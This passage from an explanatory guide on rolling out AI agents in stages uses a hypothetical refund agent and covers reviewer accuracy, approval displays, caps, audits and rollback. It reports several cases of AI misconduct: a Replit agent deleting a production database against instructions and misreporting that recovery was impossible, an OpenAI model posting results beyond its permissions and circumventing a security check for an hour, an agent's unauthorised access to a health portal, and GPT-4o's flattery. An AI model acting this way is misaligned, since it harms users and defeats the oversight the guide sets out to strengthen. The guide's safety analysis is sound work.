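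In recent experiments with agents, people missed a large share of errors. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds approved or refused each of a simulated assistant's 18 actions. They stopped 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, and spent about 8 seconds on each decision. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 32% let it buy a $25 lounge pass.

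Another group in the same study set rules in advance and saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. People who see fewer prompts don't necessarily answer them more carefully. However, the groups weren't fully comparable, because Yan recruited some of the second group later and their rules determined which actions they were asked about.

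Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught the errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 people found errors faster with a new display of an agent's work, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change.

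Experts miss errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. These rates won't transfer directly to refund clerks, but a retailer has little reason to assume its clerks will catch every error.

### What a reviewer has to see

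The prompt "Refund $40 to the original card?" doesn't give a clerk enough information to judge the refund. The amount and card may be correct, but another clerk may have refunded the same purchase yesterday. Approval prompts for coding agents often omit such context too. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), approving a routine-looking command to run a script authorises whatever code the script contains.

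*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much better information helps people who approve an agent's actions. In one scenario, the user allowed an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The tool, recipient and file name all looked fine, and only the earlier steps revealed the problem. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four information displays, made 960 decisions.

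| What reviewers saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all. Organising the facts may have helped further, but the adjusted difference was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval that included no effect. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers missed 7 of 30 with each of the two fuller displays. Half the proposals were unsafe, so clerks who rarely see a bad refund might do worse with any of these displays.

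Hossain and colleagues derive four principles for the display, which the retailer could apply as follows:

- Quote the customer's request and the relevant policy rule.
- Show the exact amount, order and card that the payment tool will use, and ask again if any of them changes after approval.
- State the combined result, for example "This brings refunds on the $40 kettle to $80."
- Link that statement to the payment records, and say so if a record is missing.

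The clerk should also see whether the retailer can undo the action and what else it will trigger, such as a cancellation notice to the warehouse. For the 300 multi-write requests, the screen should show the whole plan. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes how Claude Code's Plan Mode does this and lets the user edit the plan before anything happens.

These facts should come from the order and payment systems, not from the agent's summary. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent added only two items to a food order but logged three, and one participant believed the log. Attackers may exploit the same trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

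Software can do some checks without a clerk. Hossain and colleagues also used their monitoring software to block actions automatically. In 120 attacks on one agent, this reduced unsafe effects from 52 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The retailer's software can likewise reject a second refund for the same item and leave clerks to judge whether the customer's claim is believable.

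### How much time each case gets

At 2 minutes each, 400 reviews take about 13 hours a week. If the retailer's volume doubles to 4,000 requests and coverage stays at 80%, clerks have 800 cases to review, about 32 of them wrong. With the same staff, they have 1 minute per case.

| Response | Reviews | Time per case | Weekly cost | Wrong refunds stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire more clerks | 800 | 2 minutes | $1,600 | 19, at a 60% catch rate |
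| Review faster | 800 | 1 minute | $800 | 32 × the unknown one-minute catch rate |
| Raise coverage to 90% | 400 | 2 minutes | $800 | 12, at a 60% catch rate |

Hiring prevents 7 more wrong refunds than raising coverage does, which saves $560, but it costs $800 more. Reviewing faster is better than raising coverage if clerks catch more than 37.5% of mistakes in a 1-minute review.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a hint, though it tested an AI reviewer rather than people. The reviewer caught about a third of seeded errors when it could look up one figure and all of them when it could look up nine, and each extra lookup added less than the one before. If time works the same way for clerks, halving it would reduce their catch rate by less than half, to somewhere between 30% and 60%. That range includes the break-even point of 37.5%, so the retailer would have to seed errors at the faster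 pace to find out whether the catch rate stays above it.

Surges are harder to staff for. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic's staff review about 50 flagged records a week and an incident produces 5,000, clearing them could take years. If a product recall causes a surge in refund requests, the retailer should let refunds wait or slow the agent down rather than let clerks clear the queue by spending 20 seconds on each case.

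### Finding errors that nobody reviews

Once the agent acts alone above the threshold, the retailer no longer learns which of those refunds were wrong, except for the few that draw complaints. The records contain verdicts on the 400 reviewed proposals but not on the other 1,600. If the team counts every refund without a complaint as correct, the agent will look nearly perfect above the threshold, and the team may lower the threshold without good reason.

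A random audit lets the retailer estimate the error rate among unreviewed refunds again. Each week, an employee checks a random 100 of the 1,600 unreviewed refunds against the records after payment, which takes 3.3 hours and costs $200. If the employee finds 2 wrong refunds in 400 over four weeks, the estimated error rate is 0.5%, or 8 wrong refunds a week, though the 95% interval is wide, from about 1 to 29.

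The sample has to be random, because a sample based on the agent's own warnings would miss the mistakes it can't recognise. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in American food benefits. Even when the AI found every error of the kinds it could detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the target when staff reviewed only the cases it flagged, compared with 27 when they also reviewed unflagged cases.

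The size of the audit depends on what the retailer wants to learn. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 300 audited refunds is enough to show that the error rate is below 1%. But at the error rate expected from the shadow run, 6 in 1,600 or 0.375%, there is only about a 32% chance that 300 audits will find no errors. To estimate the error rate to within 0.3 percentage points either way, the retailer would have to audit about 1,600 refunds, a full week's worth.

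Noticing that the agent has become much worse takes fewer audits. The retailer could investigate whenever it finds at least five errors in four weeks' 400 audits. At the expected error rate of 0.375%, this would cause a false alarm in about 2% of four-week periods. If the rate rose to 2%, the retailer would have about a 90% chance of investigating after four weeks at the new rate. That rise would cost an extra $2,080 a week, so the $200 audit is good value.

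Auditors miss errors too. If they catch 60% of wrong refunds and find 2 in 400 cases, the true error rate is probably about 0.8%, not 0.5%. The retailer should therefore seed errors into the audit as well. It can also give auditors more than 2 minutes per case, since no customer is waiting.

The audit also shows where the retailer could reduce losses. Based on the shadow-run figures, about 6 wrong refunds a week go out without review, and at a 60% catch rate clerks approve about 6 more. Improving the review could therefore prevent as many losses as improving the agent's work above the threshold. The retailer may reduce the audit as evidence accumulates, as the Utah prescription pilot does by lowering its level of review in steps, but at 50 refunds a week, collecting the 400 cases that the alarm rule needs would take eight weeks instead of four.

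## Allowing the first real actions under limits

Before the refund agent pays anyone, the retailer decides how much it is willing to lose and sets caps that keep the agent within that amount.

### Which permissions to grant first

A workable order is to allow the agent reversible actions before irreversible ones, internal actions before those that reach a customer, and small amounts before large ones. The agent should also need a clerk's approval at first, and act without it only later.

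The rules can conflict. A courier booking involves an outside company, but the retailer can cancel it until collection. A message to a customer involves no payment, but nobody can take it back. The retailer should compare the largest unrecoverable loss each action could cause, which here means allowing the booking before the message. For the refund agent, the order might be as follows (all limits are invented).

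| Step | New permission | Clerk's approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal notes | None |
| 2 | Courier bookings | None |
| 3 | Card refunds up to $20 | Every refund |
| 4 | Card refunds up to $80 | Every refund |
| 5 | Card refunds up to $80, for a tenth of single-write requests | Only for scores below 0.99 |
| 6 | Several writes in sequence, without bulk cancellations | Every plan |
| 7 | Bulk cancellations | Every cancellation, in full production too |

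Steps 3 and 4 are still needed after a shadow run in which employees judged hundreds of proposals, because the shadow run never tested the live payment account. In these steps, a clerk sees each refund before the money leaves. When the clerk stops a wrong refund, the retailer should record it as a failure by the agent. Otherwise the agent will look ready for step 5 because the clerk caught its mistakes.

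### Limits and the largest loss they permit

The agent needs its own payment service account that can make refunds but not change saved cards. Its account for the order system shouldn't allow cancellations until step 6. With separate accounts, the retailer can shut off the agent if something goes wrong without locking out the clerks, and can see in the payment log which refunds the agent made.

Caps on amount and number set the largest possible loss:

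largest loss in a period = most actions allowed in the period × largest loss from one action.

Suppose that in step 5 the retailer caps each refund at $80 (again, an invented figure) and also limits how many refunds the agent can pay.

| Limits on number | Largest loss in one hour | Largest loss in one week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 an hour | $800 | $134,400 |
| 10 an hour and 40 a day | $800 | $22,400 |
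| 10 an hour, 40 a day and 200 a week | $800 | $16,000 |

An hourly limit alone protects the retailer very little over a week, because the agent works at night too. The retailer would lose the full $16,000 only if the agent got every refund wrong and nobody noticed for days. At a 1% failure rate, the 170 requests in step 5 would cost about $136 a week. A single wrong bulk cancellation would cost $2,000, more than the agent could lose on refunds in two hours.

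The limits have to be in software that the agent can't change, and small errors in that software can multiply the loss. If the hourly count resets on the hour, the agent can pay 10 refunds at 10:59 and another 10 at 11:00, and lose $1,600 in two minutes. Counting refunds over the previous 60 minutes avoids this. If the retailer runs five copies of the agent and each keeps its own count, the hourly limit becomes 50 refunds and the largest loss becomes $4,000. The software should also count each refund when the agent requests it, because a payment can go through even if its confirmation is lost.

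The retailer should fill the tenth of requests by choosing customers at random, so that someone who writes twice doesn't get the agent once and a clerk the next time. Random choice also lets the retailer compare customers served by the agent with those served by clerks. If complaints rise equally in both groups that week, the agent probably isn't the cause.

A delay holds each refund for perhaps 30 minutes after the agent decides on it, so that the retailer can cancel waiting refunds if it finds a problem. The delay only helps if somebody or something checks the queue in the meantime, for example a program that looks for two refunds on the same item.

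### Two cases in which a limit was missing

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the SaaStr community for software founders, reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted the production database of an app he was building. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing, but it had no separate account for development work and could still write to the live data, so his instruction was the only safeguard. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that development and production databases would be separated automatically.

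The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the database. A team that relies on an agent to judge whether its own mistakes are reversible may give up on recoverable data.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, described a similar loss in early 2026. He was using Claude Code to manage his servers through Terraform, and the agent ran the command that destroys everything Terraform manages. This deleted the production database and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the data about a day later. The setup lacked a human check of each destructive command and a backup that the agent's account couldn't delete. A cap on the number of actions wouldn't have helped, since one command did all the damage.

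### Restoring, compensating and what neither can do

The retailer can undo some actions by restoring the earlier state. If the agent overwrites an internal note, an employee can put back the old text, provided nobody has acted on the new one.

For other actions, the retailer can only compensate by taking a new action that offsets the first. It can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but the customer may refuse or may already have spent the money, and asking takes staff time. The retailer should therefore assume that it will recover no money when it calculates its largest possible loss.

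An email can't be offset in this way because it transfers information. After a correction, the customer still knows what the first email said and may have thrown away the kettle because of it. If the first email contained another customer's address, a correction doesn't help. The retailer can therefore take back an email only if it delays sending it.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked out in 1987 how to compensate for a sequence of actions, which they called a saga. Each step T has a compensating step C. If the sequence fails after step k, the system runs the compensations in reverse:

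T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁.

Suppose the refund agent cancels part of an order, refunds the difference and then can't book a courier for the rest. The saga would reclaim the refund and reinstate the cancelled items, but it can't reinstate them if another customer has bought the stock. The agent should therefore book the courier first, because the retailer can still cancel the booking if a later step fails, and message the customer last.

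Recent research applies these ideas to agents. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses sagas for plans that several language-model agents carry out together. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lets agents repair cloud systems and undo a repair that makes a system's condition worse. Undoing a repair works well when software can measure the damage within minutes. But a payment service can't distinguish a wrong refund from a right one, so somebody has to find the mistake before the retailer can undo it.

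Compensation can also fail halfway, so it needs the same protection against duplicates as the original payment. Gupta and colleagues require it in every action tool that Nubank's customer-service agents use.

### Stop rules and rehearsing the rollback

Some events should stop the agent the first time they happen. For the refund agent, these include a payment to a card other than the original, a second payment for the same item, and any write not listed in the inventory. Each suggests that a control has failed, so there is little reason to wait for more cases.

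The rule for stopping the agent over ordinary wrong refunds needs to be based on a count. Suppose an employee checks all 170 of the week's requests after payment, which costs $340, and the retailer stops the agent at the fourth wrong refund in a week. At the 0.5% failure rate allowed in the criterion sheet, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 1% of weeks. If the true rate were 3%, the rule would stop the agent within a week about 75% of the time. These figures hold only if the employee catches every error, which the retailer has to test.

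The employee also has to check often enough for the speed at which the agent acts. If they check only in the evening, a fault that starts in the morning can continue all day, with only the daily cap limiting the loss to $3,200.

AWS recommends alarms that automatically restore the previous version when quality falls below a threshold, and advises deliberately triggering a rollback before one is needed. But a first release has no previous version to restore, so if it fails, the retailer has to send the requests back to clerks. The retailer therefore shouldn't reduce its number of clerks yet. Restoring an old version also doesn't recover money the new one has already paid out.

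A rehearsal for the refund agent might go like this:

1. Revoke the agent's access to payments and time how long it takes for them to stop.
2. Cancel the refunds still waiting in the queue.
3. List the episodes that stopped halfway, such as orders cancelled but not refunded, and give them to clerks.
4. Find every refund the agent has paid since the imagined fault began.

If the first step takes an hour instead of a minute, the agent can pay another 10 refunds. Any clerk should be allowed to stop the agent without asking permission, but only the head of customer service should restart it.

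### A customer-support agent that started at 1%

Nubank releases new versions of its agents to between 1% and 5% of traffic. Gupta and colleagues describe how the bank tried ten versions of its card-delivery agent, starting each at 1% and raising the share later. The first version could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to a person. Later versions gained tools for reading delivery records and customer data before they gained the most consequential write permission, issuing a replacement card.

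The share of customers who solved their problem without a human was 29 percentage points higher than with earlier versions. Satisfaction, measured by how likely customers were to recommend the service, was 37 points higher. Gupta and colleagues don't report how long a version stayed at 1% or what result would have stopped it.

A 1% share suits a bank with more than 100 million users better than the retailer, whose agent would pay only about 17 refunds a week. At that rate, collecting the 3,000 real refunds the criterion sheet requires would take more than three years. At 10%, it would take about 18 weeks. If the retailer started at 10% and raised the share to half after two good weeks, it would need just over five weeks in all, plus the 30-day wait for complaints. But it would also have to raise the caps. A cap of 1,000 refunds a week permits a loss of $80,000, so the retailer would depend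 more on its stop rules.

During a rollout, Nubank monitors customer satisfaction, transfers to staff, errors and the share of problems solved without a human. The retailer can't rely on satisfaction to find wrong refunds, since customers who are refunded too much seldom complain. Gupta and colleagues also point out that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by handing the hard cases to staff.

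### The Utah prescription pilot

In Utah, an AI system made by the company Doctronic assesses requests to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the agreement.

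The patient first proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a service that holds prescription records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. Cases outside the guidelines go to a doctor. The system can renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start new ones, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The agreement lists about 190 permitted drugs.

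Doctors' review then decreases in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The figure of 250 counts patients across the whole pilot, since the agreement refers twice to the first 250 patients. Published accounts describe it differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, gives it as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, while Drug Topics (2026) gives it as 250 requests.

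Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each of the drug list's classes, of which there are at least nine, would take at least 2,250 reviews. Under the actual terms, a rarely requested drug could reach phase 2 before a doctor has reviewed any renewals of it. If 4% of the 250 patients took blood thinners (an invented share), doctors would have seen ten of them. If those ten cases had no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for blood thinners would be about 26%, compared with 1.2% for all drugs together if all 250 cases had none.

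The agreement names the measures for each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it doesn't set the level required for promotion to the next phase. It lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but doesn't name a result that would trigger this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* says public reports should disclose the results that led to each new phase. That helps outsiders judge a promotion afterwards, but officials can still decide what is good enough after they have seen the data.

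Accounts of phase 2 also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that phase. The agreement requires a review of every case, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) also describes a doctor's review soon after each prescription. Unless the state has since amended the terms in writing, the 10% figure applies to phase 3.

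#### What the 99.2% and the 91% measure

In its proposal, Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plan had matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. After five months of the pilot, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the system got worse.

The first figure compares treatment plans for people with new complaints. The comparison was lenient, because the diagnoses matched in only 81% of cases. In at least 18% of cases, the plans counted as matching even though the AI and the clinician had named different illnesses. The second figure covers existing prescriptions and reflects whether a doctor thought the information the AI had gathered justified a renewal. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed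 with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Those renewals weren't necessarily harmful.

The 91% also covers only the 72% of cases in which the AI recommended a renewal. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, who agreed with that choice 69% of the time and otherwise found it too cautious. Agreement over all cases was therefore

0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 ≈ 85%.

A higher reported figure, 97%, counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first doctor or a second one approved it, but the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned. A second review of the approved cases would probably have raised some objections too. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Agreement between doctors would be a fairer standard than 100%, but the slides give no numbers for it.

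If the rates in the five-month results held in phase 2 and each of the next 1,000 patients made one request, the AI would send about 720 renewals to pharmacies. A doctor would have wanted more information first in about 65 of them, and a second doctor would have agreed in about 22 of those 65.

#### Where the pilot stands

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's suspension. The Department of Commerce refused, saying a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months, reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements between doctors and the AI as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system, but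 the state judged the danger to typical users small.

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase 1 after seven months, and no public document appears to show that phase 2 has begun. The five-month results came from Doctronic's own doctors. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation, and the state has since started one. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that Utah had kept the program but removed two drugs from the list. The agreement runs for 12 months from its signing and allows one extension of up to a year, so the pilot needs that extension to continue beyond October 2026.

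Utah has adjusted the pattern for newer pilots. Nolla Health's AI prescribes eight acne creams and gels, and doctors review its prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients, then weekly for the next 400. The lower numbers make sense because the drugs' most likely side effects are redness and peeling. August AI, which renews prescriptions as Doctronic does, needs the regulators' written approval before it can reduce human oversight, so a phase cannot end merely because it has covered enough patients.

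### What the caps keep out of view

Rare failures can easily stay hidden. If the refund agent makes a particular mistake once in 10,000 refunds, the 3,000 refunds on the criterion sheet have only a 26% chance of including it.

Some effects depend on scale. When the agent handles a tenth of the requests, it won't exhaust the retailer's balance at the payment service, and clerks can easily take over its work. Dishonest customers also have less reason to study an agent that they reach one time in ten. Raising the share in steps will reveal some of these effects, but full traffic remains untested until the last step.

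Harm can also take longer to appear than the retailer's 30-day period. That period wouldn't catch a customer who stops buying without complaining, or a small error in stock records that nobody finds until the annual count. The Stanford summary raises the concern that patients in Utah who renew prescriptions through the AI may miss a visit where a doctor would have checked their other health problems. Reviewing each renewal wouldn't detect this, because the renewals could all be correct.

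Finally, the caps limit which cases the agent handles. Doctronic left injectable drugs off its list for safety and hopes to add some later, but good results with tablets would be little evidence of how it would do with injectables. The refund agent's record will contain no unapproved bulk cancellations and too few requests from the busiest hours, because clerks take over once the agent has paid its ten refunds.

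## Full production: late failures, changed conditions and stepping back

In full production, the refund agent handles about 88,000 single-write requests a year (all refund figures here are again invented). A mistake it makes once in 10,000 refunds, which the limited-write stage would probably have missed, now happens about nine times a year. The retailer can tolerate these mistakes at $80 each. Some failures, though, happen only once episodes get longer, more agents share the same systems, or cheating becomes worth the effort.

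### What only scale and time reveal

Testers rarely imitate the pauses in real use. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it would clear the model's older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug caused it to keep clearing the reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive, according to the company's explanation quoted by Willison (2026). InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's own checks missed the bug partly because it appeared only in stale sessions. The refund agent could have a similar fault with customers who take a day to find the photo it asked for, and testers who reply at once would never see it.

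A large audience also includes people nobody planned for. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that with 500 million weekly users, one default behaviour can't suit everyone. The retailer has far fewer customers, but some will return a gift that someone else paid for, or write on behalf of a relative who has died.

Agents that pass their own tests can also conflict with one another. Suppose the retailer runs a second agent that compensates customers for late deliveries. If a kettle arrives late and broken, both agents may refund it in full. Five agents make 10 pairs that could conflict, and ten make 45, so testing agents one at a time covers a shrinking share of what could go wrong. Shared systems may also run short of capacity. When Gretz and colleagues replayed traffic captured from agent sessions, the best number of simultaneous sessions was about half the number for public recordings,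 so a team planning from the public recordings would have bought too few computers.

Attackers arrive when an attack is profitable. If finding a wording that fools the agent takes $2,000 worth of work and each false claim brings in $80, the attacker needs 25 successful claims to break even. That took about 250 accounts when only a tenth of customers reached the agent, but it takes 25 in full production.

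### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model did things that existing tests hadn't revealed. In one case it posted a result publicly, although its user had allowed only an internal channel. In another it got around a security check through steps that each looked acceptable.

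Earlier models gave up when they met similar restrictions, but this one kept looking for a way around them, in the first case for an hour. The sandbox had looked secure partly because no agent had spent long trying to get out. If, for illustration, each attempt had a 1% chance of finding a gap, an agent would get out about 3% of the time with three attempts and about 87% of the time with 200.

OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user has looked at it. The retailer needs a similar monitor, because an agent with an $80 cap could pay a $200 refund as two payments of $80 and one of $40, each within the cap.

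Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases. It also reports seeing no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

The case is good evidence that limited release can find failures that tests miss, and that a company can step back when few people depend on the agent yet. It is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because it comes from the developer's own account, which gives no counts of incidents, catches or false alarms. OpenAI notes that the replays don't always lead the model to the same misbehaviour, so a replay without misbehaviour may be due to chance. Tests built from known incidents also can't show what new failures will occur.

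Internal deployment can still harm outsiders. OpenAI quickly withdrew the published result, but several people and another company's agent had already used it in their own work.

Whether anyone observes a problem also depends on how well they look. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal, and OpenAI found out on 11 August, 54 days later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. That agent may have run on a different model, but the delay is a reason for caution about a finding of "no serious circumvention" after a few weeks.

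### Changes that void earlier evidence

Under the retailer's criterion sheet, the count restarts whenever the model, instructions, tools or permissions change. This applies even to upgrades, since a model that is better on average can still do worse than the old one on many cases.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models 900 test questions, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three question sets. But on 5% to 8.3% of the questions in each set, the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 points, a drop that chance doesn't explain. Xu and Wu had chosen sets with plenty of questions that the models sometimes got wrong, so routine refunds would probably show fewer such drops.

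On the next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but only 0.04 under marking that allowed small differences in format. A person reading the answers would hardly notice these differences, but a payment tool that accepts only one format would reject answers in any other.

The retailer also can't save effort by retesting only the doubtful cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a measure, such as the model's confidence, that would show which cases an update had made worse, and found none that worked across tasks.

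Small edits to an agent's instructions can also make it perform worse. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to be less wordy. Together with other edits, this instruction made Claude Code worse at coding, and Anthropic reversed it four days later. The company now plans to test every such change more broadly and release changes gradually, InfoQ reports.

Some companies have described how they replaced the model in a working system:

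- Nubank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. The new model didn't look up the customer's data before replying unless its instructions explicitly said to, which GPT-4.1 had inferred. Gupta and colleagues fixed this with one added rule, after which GPT-5 did better on nearly every test and with live customers. The bank reruns its full set of tests before any migration.
- Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, compared the candidates with the old model and rejected two because they couldn't keep to the required output format. Their best automatic checker still passed an estimated 37.5% of the wrong answers on Verint's own test set, so they used human judgements to correct its results. They face such a migration about once a year.
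- Tursio needed a couple of months for its first migration and a couple of weeks once it had a fixed procedure, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025).

These teams may be unusually careful. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied code changes on GitHub that replaced a retired model. Kim estimates that developers made 82% of them after the shutdown date. Only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression test. Public code includes many hobby projects, and not every late change repaired something broken. But about 8% of the genuine migrations involved a silent failure, such as an app that identified every dog as a golden retriever.

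*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent at every model change until it passes again. The retailer would then have to hand all 2,000 weekly requests back to clerks. If the provider still offers the old model, the retailer can keep using it while the new one goes through the stages. But Anthropic, for example, promises only 60 days' notice before it retires a model. The retailer's four-week shadow run, five weeks of limited writes and 30-day wait for complaints take about 13 weeks, so the retailer has to start before the notice arrives or plan for clerks to cover the gap.

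It is still an open question what should trigger a new evaluation, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The table is a suggestion, based on the earliest stage that could reveal the new failures.

| Change | What may no longer hold | Stage to return to |
|---|---|---|
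| New model version | Every failure rate, and the calibration of the confidence scores | Sandbox, then all later stages |
| Edited instructions | Behaviour on any request, including kinds the edit doesn't mention | Sandbox and replay, then shadow mode if the edit could affect a write |
| New tool that writes | Nothing is known about the new write, and the agent may use its old tools differently | Sandbox, then limited writes for the new tool |
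| Changed replies from an existing tool | How the agent reads results and errors | Sandbox, with a test target |
| Wider permission, such as refunds up to $200 | The largest loss, and the kinds of claim the agent attracts | Shadow mode for the larger refunds, then limited writes with approval |
| New customer group | The mix of requests, the language and the share of false claims | Shadow mode for that group |
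| Another agent on the same systems | Side effects and load | Test target with both agents, then limited writes |

If the agent keeps notes from past episodes, a new model may also misread what the old one wrote. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends testing the new model on the old notes before switching.

### What to monitor when nobody knows the right answer

Rao and colleagues report that after release, the correct answers needed for comparison are often late, expensive or unavailable. The retailer therefore has to combine several incomplete signals.

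| Signal | Typical delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals by clerks or banks | Days to weeks | Mistakes nobody looked at again |
| Complaints | Days to weeks | Customers who received too much |
| Delayed losses, such as missing stock | Months | Which refund caused the loss |
| Blocked attempts, such as a payment to another card | Minutes | Mistakes within the agent's permissions |
| Random audits | About a week | Rare mistakes, and any the auditor overlooks |

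A fall in complaints can even be misleading, since it may happen because the agent has started paying too much. OpenAI made a related mistake in 2025 with an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI says its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt something was off, and Willison (2025) considers overruling them the biggest error. OpenAI released the update and then had to withdraw it. A larger trial might not have helped, because people often like flattery.

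Blocked attempts deserve attention even if they achieve nothing. Mediafax reports that when an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, OpenAI sometimes wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't reached the outside service.

### How long a doubled error rate takes to show

Suppose random audits have put the error rate among the 1,600 unreviewed refunds at 1%, the most the retailer originally said it would accept, and the rate then rises to 2%. With 100 audits a week, the retailer would find an average of one wrong refund a week before the rise and two after it, so a single week with two is weak evidence that the rate has risen.

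The table shows how many errors it would take to trigger an alarm if the retailer checks once at the end of each period and keeps the chance of a false alarm at about 5% or less.

| Weeks at the new rate | Errors expected at 1% | Errors expected at 2% | Alarm at | False alarm if still 1% | Chance of noticing 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 5% | 55% |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 3% | 73% |
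| 10 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 5% | 85% |

The retailer needs about ten weeks to be reasonably sure of noticing a change in the rate, assuming it already knows the old rate well. Otherwise, it needs roughly 1,800 audits from before the change and another 1,800 from after it.

In practice, the retailer doesn't know when the change happened and wants to look every week. A cumulative-sum chart, a method from factory quality control, allows this. It keeps a running score much like the sequential test used for promotion:

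- Each wrong refund adds ln(0.02/0.01), or about 0.693.
- Each correct refund subtracts ln(0.99/0.98), or about 0.0102.
- The score never drops below zero, so a good spring can't hide a bad summer.

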